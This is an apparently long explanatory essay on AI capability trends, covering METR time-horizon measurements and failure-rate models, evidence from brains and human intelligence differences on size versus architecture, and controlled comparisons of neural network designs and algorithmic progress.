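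Larger models handled greater length better than smaller ones did, but they handled a record full of mistakes no better. Removing the old answers from the context reduced this problem. Models trained to reason before answering did not have it, and their accuracy on the hundredth turn stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Telling a model to check its own work was less effective.

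Reasoning also allowed far longer chains within a single answer. Without it, even very large models could not reliably add up more than about six numbers at once. With it, the longest sums that models completed at least 80% of the time varied enormously:

| Model (2025) | Steps in one answer | Implied error rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
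| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

The last column applies the formula with s = 80% and assumes that an error is equally likely at every step. Few people could add two thousand numbers in their heads without a mistake, though any spreadsheet could. A model can also split a sum into parts, which it couldn't do if each step depended on the last in a more complicated way.

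The experiment gives some support to both sides of the wider argument. Larger models kept going for many more turns even after accuracy on the first step had almost reached 100%, so scale still brought substantial gains on long tasks when short tests suggested little room for improvement. That favours those who expect machines to out-think people. But letting several copies of a model vote on the answer, one of the easy ways to use extra computing power, brought only marginal gains. Qwen3-Next, whose design combines two ways of handling long texts, did better than some larger models with the standard design, which hints that architecture matters, although the models may also have differed in their training.

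### METR's time horizons

Real work doesn't divide neatly into steps, so METR measures the length of tasks by how long they take people. It pays professionals with about five years' experience, on average, to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most tasks it averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then tries each task several times. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR fits a curve to the agent's success rate at different task lengths. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the agent's 50% time horizon. A four-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people four hours, though the agent usually takes a fraction of that time when it succeeds.

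*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the main points in the series. The last column shows the error rate each horizon would correspond to if an agent were equally likely to fail in each minute's worth of human work.

| Model | 50% time horizon | Failures per human-minute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 30 seconds | 75% |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 4 minutes | 16% |
| o1 (2024) | 40 minutes | 1.7% |
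| GPT-5 (2025) | 3 hours | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | 12 hours | 0.1% |

Between o1 and Claude Opus 4.6, the success rate per minute rose from 98.3% to 99.9%, and the length of task the models could complete grew eighteenfold. A test made only of one-minute tasks would have shown a gain of less than two percentage points.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, estimates from METR's data that human testers succeeded about half the time at tasks of an hour and a half, which corresponds to a 0.8% chance of failing each minute. By this measure, the best models overtook them in 2025. But the testers were new to each task and had been told to work quickly, and some may have given up on long tasks they could have finished. METR compares a model's time horizon to what a new employee or freelancer could do, because someone who already knew the code would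 need less time.

The estimates have become very uncertain for the most capable models. METR's 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model could do some of the hardest tasks in the set, which left little evidence of where its ability ended. METR had already enlarged the set in January. When it re-estimated 14 models on the larger set, most of the new horizons lay within the old margins of error (METR, 2026). In May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

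### The gap between 50% and 80%

An agent that fails half the time is of limited use, so METR also reports an 80% horizon. Ord suggested a simple way to predict it. If the failure rate is constant, an agent has a half-life, like a radioactive atom: each additional stretch of that length halves its chance of success. The formula for chains of steps then gives

80% horizon / 50% horizon = ln(0.8) / ln(0.5) ≈ 0.32.

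Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's original study, had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. A half-life would make the ratio about a third, and Ord thought 0.25 was close enough, given the noise in the data. Across all the models in the study, though, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) found that the 80% horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon.

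Claude Opus 4.5 fitted much worse. On METR's older set of tasks, its 50% horizon was about 4 hours 50 minutes, but its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, so the ratio was about 0.09. It failed surprisingly often at short tasks even though it could do surprisingly long ones. AXRP's episode *47* (2026) uses the 50% figure as an example when introducing an interview with METR's David Rein.

One explanation is that agents fail less often as a task goes on, perhaps because the worst mistakes come at the beginning. Ord had noticed something like this in METR's human testers. With a half-life of an hour and a half, they should have succeeded at only 0.4% of twelve-hour tasks, but they succeeded at more than 20%. (Ord's paper gives 6.25% instead of 0.4%, but that is the figure for six hours.) He suggested that people might be better than machines at correcting earlier mistakes.

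In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate for machines too. A new analysis had fitted METR's data with a curve that has an extra number, k. The failure rate is constant if k is 1, falls during a task if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. The estimates were around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. Each value implies a different pattern:

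| k | 80% horizon as a share of the 50% horizon | Success at four times the 50% horizon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.32 | 6% |
| 0.6 (AI agents) | 0.15 | 20% |
| 0.37 (people) | 0.05 | 31% |

Claude Opus 4.5's ratio of 0.09 lies between the last two rows and would require a k of about 0.48. For this reason, Ord had expected the model to look more like a person, and he was puzzled when its estimated k was close to that of other agents. He suspected noise.

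### Easy and hard tasks

Tasks that take humans equally long may also differ in difficulty, a possibility Ord mentioned in a footnote to his first paper. Suppose that an agent's failure rate is constant during every task, but that its half-life is 29 minutes on 40% of tasks and 18 hours on the other 60%. At 27 minutes, it succeeds at about 52% of the first kind and 98% of the second, for an average of 80%. At 4 hours 49 minutes, it almost never completes the first kind and succeeds at 83% of the second, for an average of 50%. These match the 80% and 50% horizons METR measured for Claude Opus 4.5, so differences in difficulty could explain both horizons without any change in the failure rate during a task.

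METR's records suggest that real agents behave a little like this. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A model that fails the same task every time lacks some skill or piece of knowledge, and making fewer careless slips would not help it much.

In the example, giving the difficult 40% of tasks the same half-life as the others would raise the 50% horizon from under five hours to 18 hours, and the 80% horizon from 27 minutes to almost six hours. So if weak spots hold an agent back, removing them can increase the work it can do reliably by much more than its earlier record would suggest. An agent would have to lose most of those weak spots to count as an AGI.

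The shape of the curve may also partly explain this. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that tasks become steadily harder for machines as they take people longer. They found that difficulty hardly changed between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. A small change in a model's success rate could therefore move an 80% horizon in that range a long way, and Claude Opus 4.5's, at 27 minutes, is just inside it. They also concluded that going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

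### Running the same task twice

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that METR's curves can't distinguish a failure rate that falls during each task from a mixture of easy and hard tasks. Repeated attempts at the same task can help distinguish them. If the failure rate is constant during each task, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is as likely as succeeding once at a two-hour task of the same kind, since both require two hours of work without a failure. This is true of both easy and hard tasks, so it is also true of a mixture of them, provided that the mixture is the same at every length.

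For the ten leading models in METR's newer data, Zhao's typical estimate was that succeeding at two tasks of the same length is about as likely as succeeding at one task 1.4 times as long. That ratio would be above two if agents became less likely to fail as they went on, as the earlier analysis had suggested. A ratio below two points to failure rates that rise during a task.

The finding is tentative. In the older data, all five leading models had rising failure rates even when Zhao compared only attempts made in separate batches. In the newer data, only five models had enough such attempts, and three of them showed the effect. None of the ten leading models clearly showed the effect when Zhao kept only the tasks that human testers had timed. The method also treats a two-hour task as a one-hour task that goes on for another hour, but the longer task might be harder from the start.

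A rising failure rate would fit the running-total experiment, in which one mistake made the next more likely. But Sinha and colleagues found no such effect in models that reason before they answer, as all the leading models now do. Errors in real projects can also accumulate without any weakness specific to machines, since a programmer who misunderstands the data early on will find the later work harder.

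Zhao's result also weakens Ord's comparison between people and machines. The human curve combines testers of different ability as well as tasks of different difficulty, and Ord pointed out that such a mixture would flatten it. We therefore don't know whether people recover from mistakes better than current agents do. Kwa and colleagues read failed attempts and saw that agents had improved at recovering from mistakes. An early version of GPT-4 often repeated an action that hadn't worked, while later models were much more likely to try something else.

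Time horizons at very high reliability are even harder to estimate. Ord notes that the curve with k and METR's own curve fit the data about equally well, yet one gives a 99% horizon twenty times shorter than the other. This uncertainty matters for an early AGI because nobody would let a machine run a chemical plant or a clinical trial if it failed one time in five.

### Longer and messier work

METR's tasks have clear instructions and results that a computer can check. Both features help a machine catch its own errors, but much intellectual work lacks them. METR found that its agents did considerably worse when people judged their work as a whole than when an automatic test scored it.

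In November 2026 METR published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer tasks, and some abilities were still improving exponentially. It also added tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers found none of the designs useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did.

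The novelist Ramez Naam thinks that horizons are a poor guide to real work for the same reason. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he uses figures from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI, and concludes that models can manage only much shorter tasks there than METR's chart suggests. The horizon at 80% success on OpenAI's internal research tasks also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from the chart implied. Four months is a short period, and companies may give their agents harder work as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress. But the direction agrees with METR's tests of judgement. Machines are becoming reliable fastest on tasks where they get outside feedback on their mistakes.

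## Evidence from brains and human differences

Brains offer evidence about architecture and size that doesn't depend on the history of AI, where the two have usually improved together. Species and people differ in how many neurons they have, how those neurons connect and how well they think.

Nearly all of this evidence is correlational. Nobody can double a chimpanzee's cortex and see what changes, and animals with more neurons also differ in diet, social life and upbringing. Brains cover a narrow range of designs. They are all made of slow cells, grow from an embryo, fit inside a skull and get their energy from food, so a pattern that holds from mice to people might not hold for computers.

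### Counting neurons

Elephants and some whales have larger brains than people, which long made human intelligence look like the result of a special design. *The Human Brain in Numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, 2009) questioned this by comparing neuron counts instead of brain sizes.

Brain size is a poor guide to the number of neurons. In rodents, larger brains also have larger neurons, so a brain with ten times as many neurons is 35 times as big. In primates, such a brain is only about 11 times as big. The capuchin monkey has 3.7 billion neurons in a 52-gram brain, while the capybara, a giant rodent, has only 1.6 billion in a 75-gram brain. The capuchin also behaves far more flexibly.

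Herculano-Houzel used these patterns to predict what a brain of human size should contain:

| Brain of about 1.5 kg | Neurons in total | Neurons in the cerebral cortex |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Predicted for a rodent | 12 billion | 2 billion |
| Predicted for a primate | 93 billion | 25 billion |
| Actual human | 86 billion | 16 billion |

She concluded that the human brain is a scaled-up primate brain. Its neuron count is uncertain, and *Eighty-six billion and counting* (Goriely, 2024) gives a range of 61 to 99 billion. Even 61 billion would be five times the number predicted for a rodent brain of that size, though a third below the number predicted for a primate brain.

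This is good evidence that size matters, since evolution seems to have made humans the cleverest primate largely by adding more of the same cells. But primate brains are also better designed than rodent brains, because they fit far more neurons into the same weight.

Intelligence also depends on where the neurons are. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, counted 257 billion neurons in an African elephant, three times the human number, yet elephants don't out-think us. In the elephant, 97.5% of the neurons were in the cerebellum, a region best known for coordinating movement, which left about 6 billion for the rest of the brain.

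We can also learn little about wiring from neuron counts. According to old measurements in *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers*, the prefrontal region, which is important for planning, makes up nearly 30% of the human neocortex (the layered sheet that forms most of the cortex) but 17% of a chimpanzee's. Neuroscience News' *Total Number of Neurons, Not Enlarged Prefrontal Region* (2016) describes a later study that found no such increase in the region's share of neurons. Even if that share is the same in both species, the neurons could be connected differently.

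### A different design in birds

The last common ancestor of birds and mammals lived about 324 million years ago, and birds never developed a neocortex. Yet *Why birds are smart* (Güntürkün, Pusch and Rose, 2024) reports that crows and parrots, with brains of 5 to 20 grams, perform about as well on cognitive tasks as chimpanzees, whose brains weigh about 400 grams. Ravens, for example, will turn down a small reward and pick a tool that earns them a larger one the next day.

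Birds pack about twice as many neurons into the same volume as primates do, but this explains only part of the result. A raven has 1.2 billion neurons in its pallium, the part of the brain that includes the cortex in mammals, and a chimpanzee has 7.4 billion. If the two animals are equally intelligent, the raven does it with about a sixth as many neurons.

Güntürkün and colleagues list four features that clever birds and clever mammals evolved separately. The first is a large number of neurons in the areas that link perception with action. The other three concern organisation more than size: a region that functions like the prefrontal cortex, a dense supply of dopamine to the linking areas, and a flexible way of keeping information active in working memory.

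The claim that ravens equal chimpanzees may rest on tests that are too easy. Ravens matched great apes on most of a set of tests designed for primates, but *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* (Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer, 2012) found that macaques and baboons also scored much like apes on those tests. If the tests barely distinguish baboons from chimpanzees, a raven's good score is weak evidence that ravens equal chimpanzees.

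McCaslin (2019), in *Primates vs birds*, asked more than 80 non-experts to judge how much intelligence was needed for the behaviour of two parrot species and two monkey species. They rated the larger-brained species in each pair higher, but rated neither birds nor primates higher overall. McCaslin suggests that evolution gained more by adding neurons than by adjusting brain designs. The support for this is weak because it rests on non-experts' impressions of four species, and McCaslin acknowledges that nobody has validated the method.

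### People and chimpanzees

People have about three times as many neurons as gorillas, and gorillas have about three times as many as baboons. Yet the gap in achievement between people and gorillas is far larger than that between gorillas and baboons.

One explanation is that individual people are much better thinkers. Herculano-Houzel suggests that ability may grow faster than the number of neurons, because neurons work in combination, or may jump once the number passes some threshold. Either would mean increasing returns to size.

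The other explanation is culture. People may be only somewhat cleverer as individuals but much better at learning from each other, so that knowledge accumulates. A simple model shows how much this could matter. Suppose each generation discovers one unit of knowledge and passes on a share r of everything it knows. The total then settles at

1 / (1 − r).

The total is 2 units if r is 50%, 10 if r is 90%, and 100 if r is 99%. A modest improvement in learning from others could therefore greatly increase what a species knows.

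Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, tested the two explanations on 105 German two-and-a-half-year-olds, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. Each did the same 16 tasks over three to five hours. The physical tasks involved space, quantities and causes, such as following a reward as the experimenter moved it. The social tasks involved learning from a demonstration, communicating and understanding what another person wanted. If people simply have more general intelligence, the children should have done better than the apes on both kinds of task.

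| Share of correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Learning a solution by watching | 86% | 10% | 7% |

The children were ahead overall only on the social tasks, which supports the cultural explanation. But they did better than both ape species on three of the four tasks about causes, and Herrmann and colleagues accept that humans might specialise in understanding hidden causes of every kind, including other people's thoughts. Having human experimenters might also have helped the children, although the researchers cite earlier studies in which this made no significant difference.

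The ages are a bigger problem. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, while the children's brains were still developing. A general advantage could appear later in childhood, when schooling makes it hard to separate from the effects of culture.

The two explanations may also be connected. Forss, Willems and colleagues (2016), in *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species*, gave problems to zoo orangutans from a sociable species and a more solitary one. The sociable species did better, as we would expect if evolving to learn from others also makes animals better at solving problems on their own.

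The ability to learn from others is part of a mind's architecture, although Hanson used culture to argue against powerful architectural insights. If the cultural explanation is right, a fairly small change in architecture had huge effects because it let people acquire far more content. Language models already learn from most of what people have written, so the first AGI may have little left to gain from the same change.

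### Differences between people

Researchers can compare people's intelligence with their brain size, working memory and mental speed. They usually report a correlation, which is 0 if two things are unrelated and 1 if they rise together perfectly. Squaring it gives the share of the variation in one that goes along with variation in the other.

*Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations* (Pietschnig, Gerdesmann et al., 2022) is the largest analysis of brain volume and IQ. It covered more than 26,000 people and found a correlation of 0.24, which means brain volume accounts for about 6% of the variation in IQ. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave correlations from 0.10 to 0.37.

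*Working Memory and Intelligence* (Ackerman, Beier and Boyle, 2005) found an average correlation of 0.48 between working memory and intelligence across 86 samples. *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* (Hagemann, Ihmels and colleagues, 2023) describes other analyses that reached 0.72 and 0.85 with statistical models that combine several tests and remove measurement error.

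People who react faster also tend to be more intelligent. The average correlation between response time and ability across 172 studies was −0.24, according to *Binding Costs in Processing Efficiency as Determinants of Cognitive Ability*. The link is stronger when the task requires a choice. *The relationship between intelligence and reaction time varies with age* cites correlations from −0.22 for simple reactions to −0.4 for choosing among eight responses.

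The table converts the main figures into IQ points, on the usual scale where one standard deviation is 15 points. A person one standard deviation above average scores higher than about 84% of people.

| One standard deviation more | Correlation | Expected difference in IQ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Brain volume | 0.24 | 3.6 points |
| Working memory, average estimate | 0.48 | 7.2 points |
| Working memory, highest estimate | 0.85 | 12.8 points |
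| Speed | 0.24 | 3.6 points |

### Would relaxing one limit help?

Differences in one mental ability needn't cause differences in another. Good health in childhood, for example, might improve memory, speed and reasoning together, in which case raising one of them later would not improve the others. Only experiments can rule this out.

Hagemann and colleagues had 60 people solve visual reasoning puzzles while doing a second task. Scores fell when the second task occupied the part of working memory that directs attention, and this interference accounted for 15% of the variation in scores. Reducing available working memory therefore makes reasoning worse. The same interference accounted for 40% of the variation in scores on tests of working memory itself, so reasoning must also depend on other things.

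Adding working memory has been much harder. A review of 87 training studies found that people improved by about 0.8 standard deviations on the tasks they practised, 0.3 on other tests of working memory, and less than 0.1 on tests of reasoning, reading and arithmetic. The training increased working memory too little to be a good test of whether having more helps. Even if the whole correlation of 0.48 between working memory and intelligence were causal, an increase of 0.3 would raise intelligence by only 0.3 × 0.48 ≈ 0.14 standard deviations, or about 2 IQ points.

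In *Faster, but not smarter*, Schubert, Hagemann and colleagues (2018) tried to increase people's mental speed by giving them nicotine through the skin in a double-blind experiment. Faster processing didn't make them more intelligent. However, a drug can speed up a brain only slightly, and intelligence tests measure the quality of answers more than the amount of work a person finishes.

The people in these studies all had similar limits. Almost everyone's working memory holds only a few items, so we can learn little about a mind that could hold a thousand by comparing people. The comparisons do suggest that a small improvement in one limit would raise general ability only a little. Bensinger's argument relies on much larger improvements, often in several limits at once, which no study of people has tested.

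### Many small genetic differences

Genetic differences between people affect intelligence through thousands of variants, nearly all with tiny effects. Some of them probably act through brain size, since *Genome-wide meta-analysis of brain volume identifies genomic loci and genes shared with intelligence* links some of the same genes to both traits. Other variants may affect how neurons connect or signal.

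Some people infer that minds far above the present human range are possible without a new architecture. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 variants matter equally, and that everybody has an even chance of carrying the better version of each. The average person carries 500, with a standard deviation of

√(1,000 × ½ × ½) ≈ 15.8.

A person with all 1,000 better versions would be 500 / 15.8 ≈ 32 standard deviations above average, or more than 470 IQ points. Nobody like that has ever lived, because getting all of them is about as likely as tossing 1,000 heads in a row.

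The calculation assumes that small effects keep adding up far beyond the range anyone has measured. Height also depends on many variants with small effects, and the same arithmetic would predict a man about four metres tall, whose heart and skeleton would probably fail. Variants that help thinking may harm other parts of the body, and some apparent genetic effects come from upbringing, because parents provide both genes and a home.

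The conclusion depends heavily on the size of the discount. If only a fifth of the predicted gain were real, the person would be about 95 points above average, roughly where one would expect the highest scorer alive today to be. So the genetic evidence makes it plausible that ability within the human design could rise well above the average, but not far above the best existing minds.

### Did evolution stop for a reason?

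People dominate other animals largely because of their intelligence, so one might expect natural selection to have kept increasing it until further increases brought little benefit. If so, we may already be near the point where returns fall sharply.

But selection stops increasing a trait when the drawbacks of a further increase outweigh the benefits, and this can happen while the benefits are still large. The birth canal limits brain size, as Sotala mentions, and the human brain also uses roughly a fifth of the body's energy. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* attributes the limit on neuron numbers in other great apes to energy, and suggests that our ancestors overcame it. Machines have constraints too, but a data centre can draw far more power than a human body, and its size isn't limited by birth.

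For selection to favor a larger brain, the benefits also have to go to the individual who has it. If one hunter invents a better trap and the whole band copies it, everyone gets more food, but only the inventor's family has had to support the larger brain. Selection would then produce less intelligence than would be best for the group.

Evolution may not have had enough time either. If language made intelligence much more valuable, and appeared only 50,000 to 150,000 years ago, selection has had only a few thousand generations to respond. The large genetic differences between people also suggest that selection for intelligence has been fairly weak. Bensinger points out that selection never favored people for doing science.

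These replies weaken the argument a good deal, but they don't establish that returns stay high. Suppose ability rises with the logarithm of the number of neurons, while the resources needed rise in direct proportion to it. If each neuron needed a tenth of the resources, the best number of neurons would be ten times larger, but ability would rise only as much as it did with the previous tenfold increase. Cheap hardware would therefore take a machine past the point where human brains stopped growing, even if returns were already diminishing there.

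### Size or architecture?

The best evidence that size is enough is that human brains resemble those of other primates. This is far from conclusive, because brains with similar numbers of neurons can be connected very differently. There is hardly any evidence from nature about speed, since no animal thinks a thousand times faster than another.

Elephants provide the clearest evidence that architecture matters, because they have so many neurons in a part of the brain that seems to contribute little to general intelligence. Ravens would be stronger evidence if harder tests confirmed that they equal chimpanzees. The children's advantage in social learning is also evidence that architecture matters, but mainly because that advantage let them acquire more content.

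The correlations among people, the genetic evidence and the argument from evolution are roughly neutral. Brain size accounts for little of the variation in intelligence, but nobody knows how much of the rest comes from architecture. Hanson could point out that thousands of tiny genetic effects look more like many small improvements than a few powerful insights. But small improvements can add up to a large difference, as they do between an average person and a great mathematician.

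## Controlled comparisons of machine architectures

Researchers can run controlled experiments on artificial neural networks that they can't run on brains. They train two designs on the same text with the same amount of computation and compare the results, usually by the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token in text it hasn't seen. Some of the loss is irreducible, because even a perfect predictor couldn't always guess the next token. A better model can lower only the rest, called the reducible loss.

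Researchers compare a better design with a bigger computer using an efficiency multiplier, which is how many times as much computation the old design needs to match the new one. If the old design takes 300 hours to reach a certain loss and the new one takes 100 hours on the same chips, the multiplier is 3.

The result of a comparison depends on what the researchers hold fixed. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) tested networks that use the same parameters several times. These did slightly better than ordinary networks with the same number of parameters, but needed more computation per parameter.

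### Transformers and their relatives

Nearly all leading language models are transformers, which can directly access every earlier token in their context. An older design, the LSTM, processes one token at a time and carries forward a summary of fixed size. Kaplan and colleagues found that LSTMs predicted the early tokens of a passage as well as transformers did but fell behind on later ones, so the transformer's advantage was mainly a better memory.

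The shape of a transformer mattered much less. A network with 6 very wide layers had a loss within 3% of one with 48 narrower layers. But even 3% is worth something. Kaplan and colleagues found that loss fell as computation to the power −0.05, so lowering it by a factor of 1.03 takes

1.03^(1/0.05) ≈ 1.8

times as much computation.

*Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2022) compared ten designs by training more than 100 models on the same text for the same number of steps. The best design changed with model size. One of the ten was the Evolved Transformer, which an automated search had found. The table gives its scores on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests.

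| Model size | Ordinary transformer | Evolved Transformer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tiny | 56.9 | 57.1 |
| Small | 65.3 | 66.2 |
| Base | 74.0 | 70.5 |
| Large | 78.3 | 77.1 |
| Extra large | 81.5 | 78.3 |

The machine-found design did slightly better than the ordinary transformer at the two smallest sizes and worse at the others, even though it used more computation at the two largest. Another design, the Performer, saves computation by approximating the way a transformer combines information from earlier tokens. Its predictions improved by only 2.7% from the base size to the large one, compared with 8.4% for the ordinary transformer.

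The ordinary transformer gained more from extra computation than the other nine designs, though it wasn't always the best at a given size. Tay and colleagues concluded that unusual designs are risky for anyone about to pay for a large model, and suggested that this risk was why the leading models of the time had changed so little.

In Tay and colleagues' comparison, the Switch Transformer, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, seemed to gain less than half as much from extra computation as the ordinary transformer. But its large version predicted text better than the large ordinary transformer while using two-thirds of the computation, and Tay and colleagues warned that they had enlarged the biggest version badly. DeepSeek V4 Pro and other leading models now use the same basic idea, so a poor result can mean that nobody has yet learned how to enlarge a design properly.

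### Which changes mattered most

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, a gain of roughly 22,000-fold. The estimate is based on more than 200 published results, but it doesn't identify which changes produced the gain. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments designed to identify them.

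Researchers took a small modern transformer and undid its improvements one at a time, including its activation function (which determines how each artificial neuron responds to its inputs) and its optimiser (the rule that adjusts the parameters during training). Most of the changes had a multiplier below 2. All the tested changes together, including the switch from LSTMs to transformers, had a multiplier of 7.9, whereas multiplying the separate figures would have given 21.7. This is a direct example of diminishing returns to architecture, since each improvement helped less once the others were in place.

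Most of the 22,000-fold gain was still missing. Gundlach and colleagues thought that some improvements might be worth more at larger scales, so they trained LSTMs and transformers in a range of sizes, up to about 29 million parameters. Each design fitted a curve of the form

reducible loss = A × C^(−α),

where C is computation and A is a constant. The exponent α was 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for modern transformers. If the transformer gets ten times as much computation, an LSTM therefore needs

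10^(0.093/0.067) ≈ 24

times as much to keep up. The multiplier grows by a factor of about 2.4 each time. It was 7.9 at an easy target and 29 at a harder one, and extending the curves gave about 77 at the scale of 2017.

The extended curves and some estimates from other studies give a total multiplier of 3,360 at 2023 scale. The last column uses logarithms because multipliers combine by multiplication.

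| Change | Multiplier at 2023 scale | Share of the total gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LSTMs to early transformers | 352 | 72% |
| Better balance of model size and training text | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else | 2.6 | 12% |

The second row corrects a mistake by Kaplan and colleagues. They had advised developers with ten times the computation to make the model about five times larger and use only twice as much text. Later researchers found that model size and the amount of text should grow in equal proportion. Kaplan and colleagues made the mistake partly because their models were small, which is a reason for caution about the results from Gundlach and colleagues, whose models were much smaller.

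The figure of 352 is a long extrapolation, since models at the 2023 scale used tens of thousands of times more computation than the experiments did. If the difference between the two exponents were a quarter smaller or larger, the total of 3,360 would fall to 485 or rise to 35,860, even if the curves still matched the experimental results at the small end. Researchers have also spent years learning how to train transformers well, and much less time on large LSTMs, so better LSTM training might narrow the gap.

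Training data also affects the exponent. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) trained transformers on text generated by simpler and simpler language models, and the exponents shifted steadily as the text became simpler. It also reproduced several standard results with two-layer transformers, which gives some support to using small experiments.

Hanson and Yudkowsky could each find support in these results. One change seems to have helped more than all the others combined, which fits Yudkowsky's view that powerful insights exist. But the changes since then have been small, and the exponent for a 2017-style transformer was 0.089, nearly the same as for a modern one. A single large insight in eleven years fits Hanson's claim that such insights are rare.

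### Gains that need more computation

Yudkowsky suggested that a design saving a fixed percentage of compute would be worth more to a developer with more chips. The transformer seems to have done even better, because the percentage it saved grew with scale. Some measured progress therefore needs no new ideas. Gundlach and colleagues consider transformers that use only some of their parameters for each token. This design has a constant multiplier of about 2 over ordinary transformers, but its multiplier over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year if developers keep the design and enlarge their models at the usual rate.

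A similar problem had already come up in image recognition. Hernandez and Brown, in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a network from 2012, had fallen 44-fold by 2019. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* points out that this figure depends on the target. The old design can reach an easy target with a little extra computation, but it may need so much to reach a hard one that better algorithms get nearly all the credit.

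*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) applies the idea to AI systems that do AI research. The usual model multiplies the quality of the algorithms by the amount of training computation, so a better algorithm always helps. In an extreme alternative, a better algorithm helps only if there is enough computation to use it. In that case, a machine that suddenly found much better algorithms would have to wait for more chips before it could benefit fully. The truth is probably between the two, since better optimisers and the other small changes seem to help about equally at every scale.

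### How fast is software improving?

Estimates of the yearly gain differ by a factor of twenty, partly because they measure different things.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests into a single measure of capability. They then looked at three families of Meta's Llama models. The models within a family differ in size but share the same training recipe, so they show how much capability rises with computation alone. On average, capability rose by k = 0.168 units each time the natural logarithm of computation rose by 1. Among the best models, capability at a fixed amount of computation rose by 0.297 units a year, so the yearly gain in efficiency was

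e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6.

The central estimates for the three families were 4, 5 and 20, with a full uncertainty range of 1 to 50. Most of the uncertainty comes from k, because dividing by a smaller k makes the result much larger.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that, for models from 2023 to 2025, developers reduced the computation needed to match an already achieved capability by a factor of 16 to 60 each year.

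| Estimate | Period | Yearly gain | What it includes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2012–2023 | About 3x | Architecture, optimisers and other changes to initial training |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Models up to 2025 | About 6x (1–50x) | Everything except computation in the main training run |
| MIRI, 2025 | 2023–2025 | 16–60x | Catching up, including training after the initial stage |

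The highest figure probably overstates the gain from better design. Newer models may have seen more of the test questions, and their developers may have trained them with the tests in mind. Many also reason at length before answering, which takes more computation per answer but reduces the amount needed in training. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that reasoning helped about as much as a tenfold increase in initial training computation. This is a real improvement, but mostly in how a model learns and works through a problem, with little change to the network itself.

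Even estimates that agree may measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates of about 3- or 4-fold progress a year: one from 2024 by Ho and colleagues, a guess by Amodei, and one based on prices, corrected for cheaper hardware.

How much of this progress comes from architecture depends on how the word is defined. Here it includes the method of learning, so better optimisers and training for reasoning count. Most of these researchers use it only for the network's parts and connections. In that narrower sense, the switch to transformers could explain about 59% of the 22,000-fold gain on a logarithmic scale, if the extrapolated 352-fold figure is right. The other two estimates don't separate architecture from data and training, but they cover a period with no comparable change in design.

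Data may account for most of the recent gains. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared the model recipes and datasets that researchers openly published from 2019 to 2025. They found that better data explained most of the improvement, while the recipes, which included optimisers and learning schedules as well as architecture, explained less. In 2019, a typical dataset contained about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. By 2025, researchers were collecting text from the whole internet and using a trained model to select the parts most likely to help.

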